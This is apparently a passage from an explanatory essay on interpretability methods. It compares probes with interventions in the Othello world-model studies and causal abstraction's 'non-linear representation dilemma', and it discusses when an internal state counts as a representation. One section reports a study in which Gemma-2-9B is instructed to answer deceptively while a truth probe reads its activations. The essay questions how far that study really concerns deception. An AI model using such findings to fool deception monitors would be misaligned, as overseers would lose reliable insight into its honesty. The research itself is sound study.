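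The MLP probe did mislead them about how the network stores the board. They concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe is enough when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

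The relabelling also made the edits simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per board. To erase a disc, they added the vector for "empty", which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the method based on the MLP probe.

Either probe could have led to a wrong conclusion. Someone who used only the linear probe with black and white labels would have concluded that the network had barely learned the board. The MLP probe found the board, but it probably computed part of the answer itself, by combining whose disc was on a square with whose turn it was. Edits made with the MLP probe still worked, because changing a disc's colour on a given turn also changes its owner. A larger probe can therefore make up for a badly chosen label, but in doing so it hides which variable the network uses.

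In the second half of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so even here the board does not fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler shortcuts for crowded boards. Edits still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to use the board as well as the shortcuts.

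*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the result to seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the board representation is unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. This similarity does not show that all seven models use those features, and the edits remain the stronger evidence of use.

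### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

A direction can affect a model's behaviour even if much of what a probe reads along it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". From the activations just before the answer, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time.

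They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from a large set, here 16,384. These directions are called features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, then

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{and so} \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

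They then subtracted various sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | complete |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading, given how active they are | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features closest to the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
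| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the 16 features closest to the probe moved its reading over three times as much as removing the 16 shared ones, but changed half as many answers. So one can't tell which features matter to the model from the probe's weights alone.

The title claims more than that. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so what the probe decodes does affect the model's behaviour in this case. The probe is also a good guide to which features affect the answers, if we account for how active each feature is. The 16 features in the second row moved both the probe's reading and the model's answers more than any other set of 16. A feature can align perfectly with the probe and still have no effect because it is rarely active.

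It is also doubtful how much the experiment has to do with deception. In one test with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 of them before any features were removed, and 40% of its answers were correct. A model that lied consistently would have got none right. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of directional control. But only 90 answers were "False" to begin with, so the rates of change are 12% and 4%, a less striking difference. The features may partly control a tendency to answer "True". The study covers only one model and one layer.

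### Interventions have a capacity problem too

An intervention that tests for a whole algorithm has to find the algorithm's variables in the activations. If the method used to find them is powerful enough, it can compute the variables itself, just as a large probe can.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way of asking whether a network implements a given algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first computes whether a number is even and then uses the result to choose an answer. The test goes as follows:

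1. Run the network on two inputs, such as 48 and 7, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Apply an alignment map $\phi$ that turns each activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to encode evenness.
3. Replace those numbers for 48 with the ones for 7.
4. Use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the list back into activations, and let the network continue.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if someone changed "even" to "odd" halfway through.

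Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Most researchers use a linear $\phi$, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs give different activations at each layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes plausible for language models. Another is that every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations. Their formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, without any swaps.

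Roughly, the first assumption lets $\phi$ identify each input and assign it whatever variables the algorithm would have computed. The second lets $\phi^{-1}$ map any swap to activations that happen to make the later layers give the right output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights and the smallest trained Pythia models both reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, although neither can do the task. On another task, comparing pairs of objects, random networks reached over 80% on the same measure.

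Sutter and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless we also assume something about how the network encodes information. A linear map avoids this problem but may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The dispute over simple and complex probes raises the same issue, except that probes are tested against labels and causal abstraction is tested against the network's behaviour.

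Some of the same remedies apply. Running the intervention on an untrained network would have shown that the perfect scores were meaningless. The map's complexity is also informative, since the language models needed simpler maps to reach a perfect score as they trained.

The Othello edits are much less open to this objection. An intervention is most convincing when it cannot be fitted to the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers usually train an alignment map until the swaps produce the outputs they want, but Nanda and colleagues added fixed vectors that they had found from board labels alone.

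### When a readable state counts as a representation

Engineers often call any vector inside a network a representation, as this account does. Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean something stricter. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state of a system to represent a feature of the world or of its input:

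- **Information:** the state has mutual information with the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information, so that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about.
- **Behaviour:** using the information enables the system to behave reliably with respect to the feature, even when conditions vary a little.
- **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

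Yetman compares the four conditions to a proposal Harding made in 2023, and takes no position on whether all four are necessary. A street map of Toronto illustrates how the conditions differ. Someone who uses the map to find their way meets all four, while someone who only soaks up spilled milk with it has the same information but makes no use of it. The map also has information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

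A probe that beats its baseline on new items establishes only the first condition, and even an untrained network meets that condition for any answer the prompt determines. The other three require evidence about the system's own behaviour. An intervention has to change that behaviour in a way that fits the content. It is not enough that the intervention makes the system perform worse, because removing random directions does that too.

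The Othello board meets this standard well. When researchers edited the board represented in the network's activations, the network predicted the moves that were legal on the new board, including for boards that no legal game could produce. The phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer meet the first condition, but there is little evidence that they meet the last.

For V-probing, even running the test is difficult. When Qwen solves a zebra puzzle normally, the input doesn't contain the special token that the probe reads, and the embeddings are the original ones. The probe's direction may therefore not correspond to anything in the activations of a normal run, so there is no obvious direction to remove or push along.

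A researcher could instead transplant the activations from a puzzle in which Carol lives in house 3 into one in which she lives in house 1, and see whether the model then writes that she lives in house 3. But the transplanted activations would also encode the clues, and the model could work out the new answer from those as it writes. The test would have to change the stored answer without changing the clues, which requires knowing where the model stores the answer, if it does.
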